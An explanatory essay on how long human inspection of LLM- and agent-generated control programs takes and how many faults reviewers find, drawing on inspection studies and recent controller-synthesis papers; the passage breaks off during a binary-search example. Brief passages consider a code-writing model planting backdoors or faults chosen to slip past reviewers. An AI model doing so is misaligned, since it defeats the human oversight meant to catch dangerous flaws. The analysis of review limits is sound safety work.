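# Human review of machine-generated controllers: how long inspection takes and what it can verify

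## What are machine-generated controllers, and why are they said to be easy to check?

A controller is a program that repeatedly reads measurements of a system and chooses the next action on it. Controllers run lifts, insulin pumps, autopilots and steel mills. Engineers designed them by hand for most of the field's history, but software can now produce them too, sometimes from an engineer's drawing and sometimes with no human design. Many of these machine-generated controllers are only a page or two of readable code, and their makers argue that people can therefore check them before using them where a failure could kill. The strength of that argument depends on what a check involves, how long it takes and what it can find.

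A thermostat is one of the simplest controllers. Once a minute it reads the temperature of a room. Below 19 °C it switches the heater on, above 21 °C it switches the heater off, and in between it leaves the heater as it was. Those rules are the controller. The room and the heater are what engineers call the plant, the physical system that a controller acts on. Controller and plant together form a closed loop because each responds to the other. The heater warms the room, and the readings rise until the controller switches the heater off.

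Anyone can read the thermostat's rules in a few seconds, but the rules alone are not enough to predict how warm the room will get. If the heater is an old iron radiator that gives off heat for half an hour after it switches off, the room may climb to 24 °C even though the program works as its author intended. The peak temperature depends on the whole closed loop, which includes the heater and the room as well as the code.

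### Three routes to generated code

In the oldest method, an engineer designs the control law and draws it as a diagram of blocks joined by lines, with a block for each sum, delay or switch. A code generator then translates the diagram into a language such as C.

Another method starts with a neural network. Reinforcement learning trains the network by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The trained network consists of thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. A second program can then record what the network does in many situations and fit a decision tree that imitates it. The tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements.

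Most of the recent claims concern a newer method, in which a language model searches for a good program. The model writes a controller in ordinary code, a simulator runs it against the plant, and the model revises the code based on the score. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which each prompt contains two of the best programs so far and an instruction to improve on them. Because language models choose numbers badly, a separate optimiser replaces every constant in the new program with a placeholder and tunes the placeholders in simulation. On a simulated four-legged robot, this tuning raised the reward from 62 to 181. The constants in the final program are the ones that scored best, so a reader will find no other reason why a threshold is, for example, 0.37.

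In later work, a coding agent runs the whole loop. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read their output.

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, describe one turn of such a loop in the video game Pong, where a paddle has to return a ball. The language model received the positions and velocities of the objects on the screen, the list of permitted actions, its current controller and a record of the last game. That controller steered the paddle towards the ball's present height and held still whenever the paddle was within 8 pixels of it. The record showed the paddle arriving late again and again, and the game ended at −8. The model then rewrote the target as

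predicted height = present height + 5 × (change in height per time step)

and cut the tolerance to 4 pixels. The next game ended at +18. A person with no training in control can follow that change and see why it helped, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

Most revisions do not improve the controller. Across 360 Atari games in the same study, 72% scored below the best controller that the run had already found, so the procedure keeps the best one and discards the rest. The final program is therefore selected by its score, which reflects only the situations that happened to arise in the game.

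### What the generated controllers have done

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, used this kind of search on LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The controller receives eight measurements (position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn and whether each leg touches the ground) and either fires the left, right or main engine or does nothing. After about 200 calls to the language model GPT-4o, the search produced a 59-line Python function that succeeded in 70% of landings, compared with 60% for a neural network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

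These percentages count an episode as a success if its total reward is at least 200. By average reward, the network did much better than the program, with 214 against 144. Guo and colleagues give no spread for the 70%, and each program was scored on only ten episodes during the search, so a ten-point gap is weak evidence that the program lands better. They also say the longer search shortened the code from 80 lines to 59, but their own table lists the programs from the shorter search at 30 to 50 lines.

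The code is easy to follow. In the simplified excerpt that Guo and colleagues print, the program divides the descent into three bands of height. In the top band, it fires the main engine if the craft falls faster than 1.0 and uses the side engines against tilt. In the middle band, it lowers the speed limit to 0.5 and also corrects sideways drift. Near the ground, the limit drops to 0.2. A careful reader will notice that the excerpt has no test for tilt in the lowest band. This may be harmless, since the full program has extra rules for rotation and leg contact, and the craft may always be upright by then. But whether it is upright depends on the physics of the descent, which the reader would have to work out from something other than the code.

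Fluids are harder to control. Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, tested coding agents on 13 simulated tasks, including reducing the drag on a cylinder with small jets and calming the waves in a falling film of liquid. The agents had the same budget of simulation steps as the neural networks they were compared with. The best agent-written controller beat the best of three reinforcement-learning methods on 8 tasks, matched it on 2 and did worse on 3. In a turbulent channel, it reduced drag by almost 40%, compared with roughly 30% for the network. OpenAI's Codex, the main agent in the study, cost an average of $11.90 per task.

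Garnier and colleagues print their controllers, so readers can check how well the description "compact and interpretable" fits. The controller for mixing a fluid alternates between two actions every four steps, and another follows a fixed timetable of 18 values. Neither uses any measurement, so neither forms a closed loop in the sense above. The falling-film controller measures the shape of the wave upstream of each jet, waits eleven steps while the wave travels, and then acts. A fluid dynamicist would recognise this mechanism, though Garnier and colleagues warn against reading a physical model into coefficients such as 0.5847514. One of the cylinder controllers fits on a few lines only because a single symbol stands for a learned list of weights, one for every number in the observation. The controller uses these weights to compute a weighted sum, which has the same form as a single artificial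 neuron, and its brevity does little to help a reader predict what it will do.

The blog post *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes how Codex wrote controllers for video games and simulated robots. It follows the controller for the game Breakout revision by revision. An early program scored 387 before the ball got stuck on a repeating path that hit no new bricks. Codex added a periodic nudge to the aim, which raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and relaxing the nudge late in the game, when the ball was close to the paddle, raised it to the maximum of 864. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, a rhythmic gait written as rules scored about 2,300, and the final version scored about 6,000, within the usual range for reinforcement learning. The controller for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, averaged 11,837 over five episodes.

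Most of the gain on Ant came from putting a physics simulator inside the controller. At every step, the program tries dozens of short sequences of small corrections in a simulated copy of the robot and applies the first correction from the best sequence. A reviewer must therefore also review the simulator or trust it unchecked. Weng still lists explainability first among the method's advantages, because such policies "can often be translated into plain language", but also cautions that line counts do not measure how entangled a program is.

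By November 2026 the claims had become broader. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, gave a coding agent the simulator's source code. They report that the resulting programs match or outperform conventional reinforcement learning with much less practice, and that they contain "interpretable decision rules". Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *ControlHarbor*, report more modest results from 330 one-hour sessions with three of Anthropic's Claude models. They asked for a single Python file and banned neural networks, so that an engineer could read, check and modify the result. On three simulated walking machines, the agents reached the target speed and at least 90% of the neural network's score in 1 of 9, 3 of 9 and 3 of 9 sessions. The three humanoid controllers that met both targets all failed once the experimenters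 weakened the motors. When the task required robustness from the start, 2 of 9 sessions produced a humanoid controller that kept its score and stayed upright.

All these results come from simulators and video games. Agent-written code has also run on real machines. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) cites Anthropic's Project Fetch, in which human teams programmed a four-legged robot with and without help from Claude. A later Claude model, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest team on the tasks the teams had completed.

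The three studies that report the most about individual programs, by Guo and colleagues, Garnier and colleagues, and Weng, all describe their controllers as readable. None of them had a person review a controller, so they don't report how long a review took or what it found. Guo and colleagues come closest to measuring readability. They name two measures, the number of lines and the cyclomatic complexity (a count of the independent paths through the code), but report results only for the number of lines.

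### From readable to trusted

People who argue for readable controllers usually start with the problems of neural networks. Bosio and colleagues call them hard to interpret, verify or deploy in safety-critical systems. Guo and colleagues say that when a network fails, engineers often cannot find the cause, and that this opacity precludes formal verification, complicates debugging and undermines trust. The claim about verification is too strong, since tools exist that prove some properties of small networks. Guo and colleagues say that with a program, an expert can see every threshold, confirm the safety constraints and change a number without retraining anything. They conclude that people can review, audit and certify a 59-line function in ways that are impossible for a network with 10,000 parameters, and that for safety-critical uses this is worth some loss of average reward.

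*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, an online essay, makes a more general form of the argument. It starts from the idea that people can trust some answers without trusting their source. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing anything about the mathematician, but has to rely on the skill of whoever suggests a chess move unless the reader also plays well. The essay proposes asking an opaque model for a transparent program that produces chess moves or medical advice, instead of asking for the move or advice directly, and then checking the program. For a medical system, people might establish once and for all that no input leads it to recommend homeopathy, and they would then not need to trust the model that wrote it.

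One commenter doubted that anybody could write a transparent program for a task as broad as general intelligence. This hardly matters for controllers, because landing a craft or damping a wave is a narrow task and the programs already exist. Another objection, more relevant to controllers, was that hard tasks are full of edge cases on which ad hoc rules tend to break, so transparency would help people understand failures afterwards but wouldn't make them rarer. The essay's author replied that the main problem with rule-based systems had been the labour of writing them, which many language models working together could now supply, and that some loss of performance was acceptable.

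In reply to a third commenter, the author conceded that the model that writes the program must at least be willing to write it "without hiding any trojans or backdoors that you are not able to detect". This concession is more damaging, because the proposal was supposed to remove the need to trust the model. That need remains wherever reviewers could miss a flaw, whether planted or accidental, so the argument is only as strong as their ability to find flaws.

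The comparison with proofs also makes controllers seem easier to check than they are. A proof comes with a theorem, and checking it means confirming that each line follows from earlier ones until the theorem is reached. A controller usually comes with no statement of what it is supposed to guarantee, so somebody has to write one, as the essay does in the homeopathy example, and then show that the guarantee holds on every input. Reading the code and finding it sensible does not show this.

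### Inspection, testing, formal verification and certification

Papers on generated controllers tend to use "inspected", "verified" and "certified" almost interchangeably, but these are separate activities, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

Inspection means that people read code systematically to find faults, without running it. Code is inspectable if a competent person can read it and follow each decision, even if it is incorrect. For example, a thermostat program that mistakenly turns the heater on above 21 °C is still inspectable. An inspection produces a list of the faults that the readers found, but it puts no upper bound on the number they missed.

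Testing means running the closed loop on particular cases and observing what happens. In *ControlHarbor*, Wei and colleagues calculate how often a controller could still fail after passing every trial. If a controller fails on a fraction *p* of starting conditions, it passes *n* random trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record still allows at 95% confidence. That rate is 7.2%, or about one failure in fourteen, for the grader's 40 hidden trials on the walking tasks, and 45% for the five trials that the agent can see while it works. Both figures hold only for the conditions that the simulator generates, and Wei and colleagues say that their grader is an empirical test and gives no proof.

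Formal verification aims to prove, with a mathematical argument usually checked by machine, that a program or a model of the closed loop meets its specification for all permitted inputs. The specification is a precise statement of what the controller must or must not do. For the thermostat, it might require that the room never exceeds 25 °C from any starting temperature between 15 and 22 °C. Proving this requires a model of the radiator and of how the room loses heat, in addition to the three rules, and the proof applies to the real room only to the extent that the model is accurate. The specification may also be a poor one, since a thermostat that never turns the heater on would satisfy this one on a winter's day. Checking that the specification matches what people want is a separate task, which engineers call validation.

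Certification is a formal decision that a system may be used, based on the evidence a standard requires. Inspection records, test results and proofs can all serve as evidence, but an authority sets the terms and makes the decision. When Guo and colleagues write that people can certify a 59-line function, they are predicting what such an authority would accept. Their own evidence is from simulated landings, 30% of which fell short of the success threshold.

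## How long does it take to inspect a short program?

One person needs 12 to 24 minutes to read a 59-line controller, such as the LunarLander program, at the speeds software engineers recommend. A formal inspection of the same program by four people takes about three and a half hours of their combined time, not counting repairs. Both figures are estimates from line counts, because no published study appears to have timed people reviewing a machine-written controller. The speeds come from other kinds of software, and some are fifty years old.

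### The steps of a formal inspection

The standard procedure dates from 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described how programmers at IBM examined code before testing it. Fagan recommends a team of four: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator who runs the inspection and preferably comes from an unrelated project.

In the first step, preparation, each member studies the code and its design documents alone, at about 125 lines an hour, using a checklist of errors found in earlier inspections. Members check, for example, whether a test looks for ON when it should look for OFF, whether it uses the right variable, and whether the program handles the case where the condition is false.

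The team then meets. One member, usually the coder, paraphrases the program aloud and covers every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. When somebody spots one, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reading continues. Fagan forbids the team to search for solutions during the meeting, because he thinks a team works best with a single objective. The meeting covers about 150 lines an hour. Meetings should last no more than two hours, with at most two a day, because teams find fewer errors as they tire.

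After the meeting, the coder corrects everything in the moderator's report, a step called rework. Fagan allows 16 hours of rework per thousand statements. In the last step, follow-up, the moderator confirms that the coder has resolved every item. If the corrections changed more than 5% of the material, the whole team inspects all the material again.

These speeds apply to systems programming, such as parts of an operating system, and Fagan calls them conservative. For a business program at the insurer Aetna, he reports 709 lines an hour in preparation and 539 in the meeting, roughly four to six times as fast. Inspection speed therefore depends heavily on the kind of program, and controllers fit neither category well.

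A generated controller also lacks some of what the procedure relies on. It has no human coder to paraphrase the program, so someone else has to learn it well enough to do so. Fagan lists an introductory talk by the designer as unnecessary for code, presumably because the same team has already inspected the design. But a program produced by a search may have no design document, and the team would have to work out the intent from the code.

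### What faster reading costs

Most programmers now review code by commenting on it in a web page, without a meeting. The best-known reading limits for this lighter kind of review come from a study at Cisco, which AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change to Cisco's teleconferencing software, in 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. Smart Bear Software, which sells the review tool that Cisco used, analysed the data and published the results.

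Smart Bear advises reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Reviewers logged far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review exceeded 200 lines, and fewer as they read faster. Smart Bear concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour was probably not looking at the code.

The evidence for these limits is weaker than their precision suggests. Nobody assigned reviewers to small or large changes at random, and a large change may contain more routine code with fewer defects to find. The time limit partly follows from the other two, since reviewing 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. Cisco's reviews averaged 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum, although a few very large ones could have raised the average. The summary omits the statistical methods, which are in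 a book chapter.

In about 15% of the reviews Smart Bear studied, the author had annotated the change for the reviewers beforehand, and those reviews found hardly any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had led reviewers to check only what the author pointed out. Smart Bear examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes and looked beyond them. A language model can also annotate its controller, but its notes save a reviewer time only if writing them leads the model to correct its mistakes, and the Cisco data don't show whether it does.

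In 2004, McCann, in *When Is It Cost Effective to Use Formal Software Inspections?*, modelled the trade-off between speed and thoroughness. McCann, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, fitted a straight line to inspection records from one of the company's projects:

share of faults found = 1 − 0.00075 × *R*

Here *R* is the number of lines covered per hour of preparation. The share counts only faults found in the inspection or in later testing. The formula gives 89% at 150 lines an hour, about 78% at 300 and 25% at 1,000. These percentages don't show how many faults reviewers find in practice, and McCann's published numbers are simulated. He substituted them for the confidential records and says they have the same characteristics, but readers can't check this.

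*R* also includes the labour of everyone who prepares. If four people each read the same 364 lines in an hour, they spend four hours of labour, so *R* is 91. One person reading alone at 91 lines an hour would give the same value.

Slow reading costs labour immediately and saves labour later, so some speed minimises the total. McCann finds it with the formula

best *R* = √(*D* / (*T* × *I* × 0.00075))

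*D* is the total hours of preparation and meeting per hour of preparation, which he sets at 4. *T* is the extra labour needed to deal with a fault in testing rather than inspection, 16 hours in his example. *I* is the number of faults per line, 0.04. The result is 91 lines an hour, at which the inspection finds 93% of the faults. In the same example, unmanaged teams prepare at about 300 lines an hour on packages of 600 lines. Preparing this fast saves 18 hours of inspection per package but adds about 60 hours of testing and repair.

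For a controller that could kill somebody, setting *T* at 16 hours greatly understates the harm of a missed fault. If *T* were a hundred times higher, the best reading speed would fall by a factor of ten, because *T* is under the square root. The new speed would be about nine lines an hour, or six and a half hours of preparation for a 59-line program. McCann warns that his straight line becomes less suitable near the ends of its range, so nobody should treat nine lines an hour as a recommendation. But the usual reading speeds suit projects in which a missed fault means a few days of office work, and reviewers should read more slowly when a missed fault would do more harm.

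### From minutes to person-hours and days

One person's reading time is the number of lines divided by the reading speed. The table shows this time at 300 lines an hour, the lower end of Smart Bear's speed limit, and at 150, Fagan's speed for the meeting. The last column is for a team of four who each prepare at 125 lines an hour and then meet to go through the code together at 150.

| Material | One reader, 300 lines an hour | One reader, 150 lines an hour | Team of four, before repairs |
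|---|---|---|---|
| One controller of 59 lines | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | 3.5 person-hours |
| One controller of 613 lines | 2 hours | 4 hours | 36 person-hours |
| 174 candidates of 59 lines each | 34 hours | 68 hours | 602 person-hours |

The last row matters when people have to choose among many programs produced by a search. At the slower speed, one reader working in sittings of 60 to 90 minutes would need at least 46 sittings to read 174 candidates. If people read only the program with the best simulator score, inspection takes 24 minutes, but no person has compared that program with the alternatives.

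Each additional reader adds the same time again, and so does each revision that needs a fresh reading. Three people who read five successive versions of a 59-line controller at 150 lines an hour spend about six hours between them. Reading only the changed lines would be quicker, but under Fagan's 5% rule, changing three lines of a 59-line controller is enough to trigger a complete reinspection. An optimiser that retunes every constant, as in the method of Bosio and colleagues, would trigger one on almost every run. McCann also thinks small changes deserve inspection. On his example figures, inspecting a change is worthwhile from about four lines upwards, and he cites an estimate that about 8% of repairs introduce a new fault.

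Other recorded inspections ran at speeds of the same order. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes an experiment in which 14 graduate students inspected a C program of more than 4,000 lines, each looking for one class of defect. The work took 66 person-hours, a rate of roughly 60 lines per person-hour. The review also describes a method without a compulsory meeting, in which two or more people typically read 1,000 lines a day, or 125 lines an hour over an eight-hour day.

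Porter and colleagues are more sceptical than Fagan about the economics of inspection, mainly because inspections take so much calendar time. They separate effort, the hours people spend working, from the interval, the time from when the code is ready until its author finishes the repairs. The interval includes waiting, for example until four busy people have a free hour in common. A release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch could require about 1,500 inspections with four or more participants each. For one such release, they estimate that inspections lengthened the schedule from 60 weeks to 70.

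Inspecting a single short controller can easily take more calendar time than working time. A 59-line program needs only about 28 minutes of preparation from each team member and a 24-minute meeting, but arranging that meeting may take days. For a 613-line program, the meeting alone runs slightly over Fagan's four-hour daily limit, so the team has to finish the next day.

Dropping the meeting would remove much of the waiting. Fagan thought teams find most errors in the meeting, but Porter and colleagues cite later studies in which reviewers found most defects during preparation. In data from 13 inspections, leaving out the meeting reduced the defects found by only 5%. Those results come from people reading code that colleagues had written. A team that has to work out what a generated program is meant to do may gain more from discussing it.

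### Why line counts mislead for controllers

All these estimates assume that every line takes the same amount of work to inspect. The controller for the video game Breakout in *Learning Beyond Gradients* shows why this assumption can be wrong. Its main rule uses simple geometry to predict where the ball will come down and moves the paddle there. A more complicated rule breaks up repeating paths. After a long time without a reward, it shifts the aim to one side, then the other, then half as far to each side.

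The program stores how long ago the last reward came, which nudge is next, and its own last action. The same picture on the screen can therefore lead to different paddle movements, depending on what happened earlier. To confirm that the paddle will reach the ball, a reader has to consider the possible histories as well as the possible positions. A single stored variable can multiply the number of cases without making the program noticeably longer.

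The constants also take time to check. Once the score reaches 432, the program corrects the paddle's position by two pixels if the ball is low and the paddle has just moved. A reader can work out that 432 is half the maximum score and marks the end of the first wall of bricks. The correction is there because the paddle responds one step after the command. But a reader has to run the game to learn whether the correction should be two pixels or three.

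A walking controller's behavior depends mostly on such constants. An early version of the Ant program moved each hip according to a sum of three sine waves. Each wave had a tuned amplitude, and the second and third also had tuned time offsets. A reviewer can read that formula in seconds but, as with the thermostat, cannot tell from the code alone how the plant will behave, which here includes whether the robot will stay on its feet.

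Lines also interfere with one another. Near the end of a Breakout game, the nudge pulled the paddle away from balls it needed to hit, so the final version relaxes it. The size of the nudge now depends on the score and the ball's height and speed, so a reviewer cannot judge any of these lines alone.

Weng calls this kind of entanglement "coupling complexity", the number of states, rules, tests and past constraints that must be considered together when changing a program. Weng argues that a 500-line policy with separate modules, good tests and clear logs may be easy to maintain, while an 80-line policy in which every line affects every other "may be a time bomb". At 150 lines an hour, a reviewer would read the first in 3 hours 20 minutes and the second in 32 minutes, even though Weng considers the second harder to maintain. Weng offers the comparison as an illustration, without measurements,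 and is discussing maintenance by a coding agent. It probably applies to human reviewers too, since they also have to keep track of the interactions, but nobody has timed them on both kinds of program.

Short pieces of code may also need more attention per line. McCann reports that in a large Java system for managing Hubble Space Telescope research grants, programmers revised small units more often per line than large ones, with revisions per line roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a unit's size. If that pattern held for controllers, a 59-line program would attract about three times as many revisions per line as a 613-line one. McCann uses revisions as a proxy for defects, but it is a rough one because programmers also revise code to add features.

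### Review times for AI-written code

The closest recent evidence concerns ordinary business software. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* (January 2026) reports a survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-review tools. In it, 38% of developers said that AI-generated code takes more effort to review than their colleagues' code, and 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but is unreliable. The survey collected opinions and did not measure review times, and Sonar benefits if people think review is hard.

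*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from 802 developers at one software company, covering January 2024 to April 2026. It compares pull requests (bundles of changes that a developer submits for inclusion in the shared code) that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. In June 2025, the company set a target of doubling its output with AI coding tools. After that, the AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final decision.

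That 20% measures elapsed time. If a reviewer reads for ten minutes, goes home and approves the change the next morning, the recorded time is most of a day. The delay could come from slower reading, longer discussion or a longer queue. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, which He and colleagues take as a sign that reviewers engaged with them more. They also caution that the label wasn't assigned at random, so AI-written changes may differ in ways that the adjustment misses.

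The pull requests were about as long as a short controller. By April 2026 the median one changed 61 lines, up from 35 before the target, which a person could read in 12 to 24 minutes at the speeds above. But in 2026 the slowest tenth of merged changes with at least one comment written by a person took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge. That span overstates the wait for review because it includes some of the programming, but it shows that reading time is a poor guide to how long a change takes to merge.

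The company kept up through automated review and approvals without comment, not by reading faster. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of reviews with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month and handled most of the extra reviews by approving changes without comment.

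## How many faults do careful readers find?

In experiments at Bosch Telecom in Germany, pairs of professional programmers found, on average, between 58% and 78% of the known faults in modules of a few hundred lines after each person had read for two to three hours. A person reading alone finds fewer, and there are some faults that almost every reader misses.

Researchers can't calculate what percentage of all faults reviewers find, because nobody knows how many faults a real program contains. Instead, they plant faults in a program, or put back faults that its author had corrected, and count how many of these reviewers find. The percentages therefore describe known faults, which may be easier to find than the ones nobody has noticed.

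### Reading compared with testing

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1985) compared reading with two kinds of testing. Their subjects were 42 university students and 32 professionals who wrote satellite support software at NASA and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation. They examined four small programs that contained 34 faults in total. Programmers had made at least 19 of these faults during development.

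Each person used all three methods, each on a different program. Code readers received the specification and the uncommented source code. They worked out what each of the smallest pieces of code did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. Functional testers received the specification and could run the program. They used the specification to choose inputs and check outputs. Structural testers received the source code, wrote inputs until every statement had run at least once, and only then saw the specification.

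Among the professionals, reading worked best. Readers found 1.24 more faults per program than testers did (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75), a lead of 16 percentage points in the share of faults found. They also found about 1.5 more faults per hour. Practice doesn't explain the lead, because these professionals mostly used functional testing in their jobs. In one student group, reading and functional testing tied and both beat structural testing, and in the other all three methods did about equally well.

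Testing did worse partly because people overlooked failures that were visible on the screen. Testers reported only 70% of the faults that their own test runs had exposed. Readers were also better at judging how well they had done. When the professionals estimated what share of the faults they had found, the readers' estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with the true share, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The functional testers' estimates were unrelated to the true share.

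These results favour reading, but they depended on a specification. A reader can notice a missing rule only by knowing that the program should have it. Basili and Selby call such gaps faults of omission, and 44% of the structural testers, who chose their inputs from the code alone, found none of them. A reviewer of a generated controller may be in a similar position. Without a written requirement, the reviewer can only suspect that the missing tilt test in the LunarLander excerpt is a fault.

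Testing has also changed since the 1980s. Basili and Selby's subjects wrote their test inputs by hand, while a simulator can now run a controller through thousands of episodes overnight and score them automatically. The 16-point lead that reading had over testing among the professionals may not hold against that kind of testing.

### More reviewers and more teams

Fagan recommended a team of four, but an experiment at the telephone-equipment maker Lucent Technologies found no benefit from using more than two reviewers. For *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (1997), Porter, Siy and colleagues followed the development of a 65,000-line compiler for 18 months. Developers carried out 88 inspections of the new code, about 55,000 lines. Following company practice, they did not inspect the other 10,000, which came from a prototype.

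The experimenters randomly assigned each piece of code, which averaged about 300 lines, to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. When there were two teams, they also chose at random whether the author had to fix the faults the first team found before the second team began. They drew the reviewers at random too, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers.

Teams of two found more faults per thousand lines than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Splitting four people into two pairs made no difference either. Making repairs between sessions brought no reliable improvement and, for teams of two, raised the typical wait for the meeting from 10 working days to 20.

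Only 13 inspections used a team of four and only 7 used a single reviewer, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of larger teams. Porter and colleagues also had to compare faults found per thousand lines, because they did not know how many faults the code contained.

The result is puzzling because reviewers rarely found the same faults, so four people should have found more between them than two. In the typical inspection, no fault appeared on more than one person's list, whether the team had two members or four. Porter and colleagues suggest that large teams discarded some real faults in the meeting, since teams of four rejected a larger share of the points their members had raised.

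The lack of overlap may also mean that each reader missed a lot. If two people read independently and each finds half of the faults, together they find three-quarters and both find a quarter, so one in three of the faults found is on both lists. If each finds only a tenth, the proportion falls to about one in twenty. Lists with nothing in common therefore suggest either that each reader found a small part of what was there or that the readers were looking for different things. Inspections usually found too few faults to tell these explanations apart. Porter and colleagues had hoped to estimate the total number of faults from the overlap but judged the method unsuitable for their data.

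Only 13% of the points reviewers raised while preparing were faults that would affect how the program worked. About half needed no change, and more than a third concerned style or ease of maintenance. A reviewer of a generated controller can expect to investigate about eight points for each fault that affects the program's behavior.

The typical inspection found 12 faults per thousand lines. At that rate, reviewers would find an average of 0.7 faults in a 59-line program, which means many inspections of short controllers would find none. The rate comes from C++ written by people, and code from a language model may have more or fewer faults.

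About 30% of the faults here were first found in the meeting, compared with roughly 5% in the studies that Porter and colleagues had reviewed two years earlier. But a meeting takes time that people could spend reading again. The lecture slides *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010) describe an experiment in which students and professionals looked for faults in requirements documents. Teams whose members each reread the document alone found more faults than teams that held a meeting after the first reading.

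Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, went back to the 88 inspections to ask why the number of faults found varied so much. Team organisation explained little of the variation, while the particular reviewers, author and piece of code explained far more. According to the lecture slides, the shares were about 2% and about 50%, and reviewer expertise is the dominant factor in how well an inspection works.

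That conclusion goes further than the evidence from the compiler project. Porter and colleagues had no usable measure of experience, so they could show that some individuals found more faults, but not why. Part of the 50% also reflects the size and function of the code, which affect how many faults there are to find. Still, the analysis gives an organisation more reason to choose reviewers carefully than to rearrange teams.

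### Giving readers a task

The reviewers at Lucent had no checklist and no assigned role. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-Experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, tested whether more guidance helps. They ran the same experiment three times at Bosch Telecom, with 20 professional developers each time. Each developer read two C modules from the company's products. The modules were 375 to 915 lines long, and each contained 8 to 16 known faults. An experienced developer had planted most of the faults, choosing kinds that testing usually finds.

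For one module, readers used a checklist of 27 questions, such as whether every variable has a value before the program uses it. For the other, each reader acted as a code analyst or a tester. Analysts wrote down what each function did and compared this with the specification. Testers made up test cases and worked through the code by hand to work out its output. Laitenberger and colleagues then paired the readers, matching an analyst with a tester in the role-based reading, and counted the faults that at least one member of each pair had found before the two met.

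Pairs with roles did better than pairs with checklists in all three runs, by about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, judging by the published effect sizes. The second result was of borderline statistical significance, but the three together are very unlikely to be due to chance. Reading with a role took more time in two of the runs but less time per fault found in all three. The developers nevertheless preferred the checklist. Of the 60, 34 said it was the easiest way to look for faults and 11 chose the roles.

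In three of the six modules, the pairs with roles together found every known fault, and in each of the other three they missed only one. So when one pair missed a fault, another had usually found it. This is encouraging, but it partly reflects how the faults were chosen, because developers can plant only faults they can think of.

The analyst's role would work well for reviewing a controller that had a written specification. The tester's role would be harder, because working through a landing by hand also means calculating how the spacecraft responds to each command. The Bosch code also ran inside larger systems, but readers could check each function against a written description without simulating anything physical.

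### What additional readers are worth

If each reader finds a given fault with probability *p*, and the readers work independently, the chance that all *n* of them miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at one half, two readers miss the fault 25% of the time and four miss it 6% of the time. One half is slightly generous. If the two members of each Bosch pair had worked independently and been equally good, pair scores of 58% and 78% would mean that each person found about 35% and 53% of the faults, respectively. At 35%, four readers would miss a fault 18% of the time.

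The formula also assumes that all faults are equally hard to find. If some are harder than others, readers tend to miss the same ones, even if they work separately. Suppose each reader finds 90% of the easy faults and 10% of the hard ones, and half of the faults are hard. A single reader still finds half of all the faults. Four readers together miss almost none of the easy ones, but they miss 66% of the hard ones, which is 33% of all the faults.

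The table shows the share of faults that every reader misses under three assumptions. In each case, a single reader finds half of the faults.

| Number of readers | All faults equally hard | One fault in ten invisible to everyone | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 28% | 41% |
| 4 | 6% | 14% | 33% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 10% | 22% |

With the mixture of easy and hard faults, it would take about 20 readers to reduce the share of missed faults to the 6% that the simple formula gives for four. No number of readers would bring the middle column below 10%. These mixtures are illustrations, and the true one for controllers is unknown. But faults do differ in difficulty, so 6% is too low for four readers who each find half of the faults.

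Readers with different knowledge would help more, because faults that are hard for one person to find may be easy for another. For a controller, that could mean pairing a programmer with an engineer who knows the plant. The studies above involved honest mistakes, but someone who writes code to mislead reviewers can choose the kind of fault they tend to miss.

### A fault in one line that experts overlooked

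Binary search is one of the first algorithms that programmers learn. It finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating the process on what remains. The program keeps two numbers, *low* and *high*, that mark the ends of the part still under search, and it calculates the middle as

*mid* = (*low* + *high*) / 2

In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that this line was wrong in the version he had written for Java's standard library, where the fault had gone unnoticed for about nine years. A well-known textbook had contained the same fault for about two decades, even though its author had given a proof that the program was correct.

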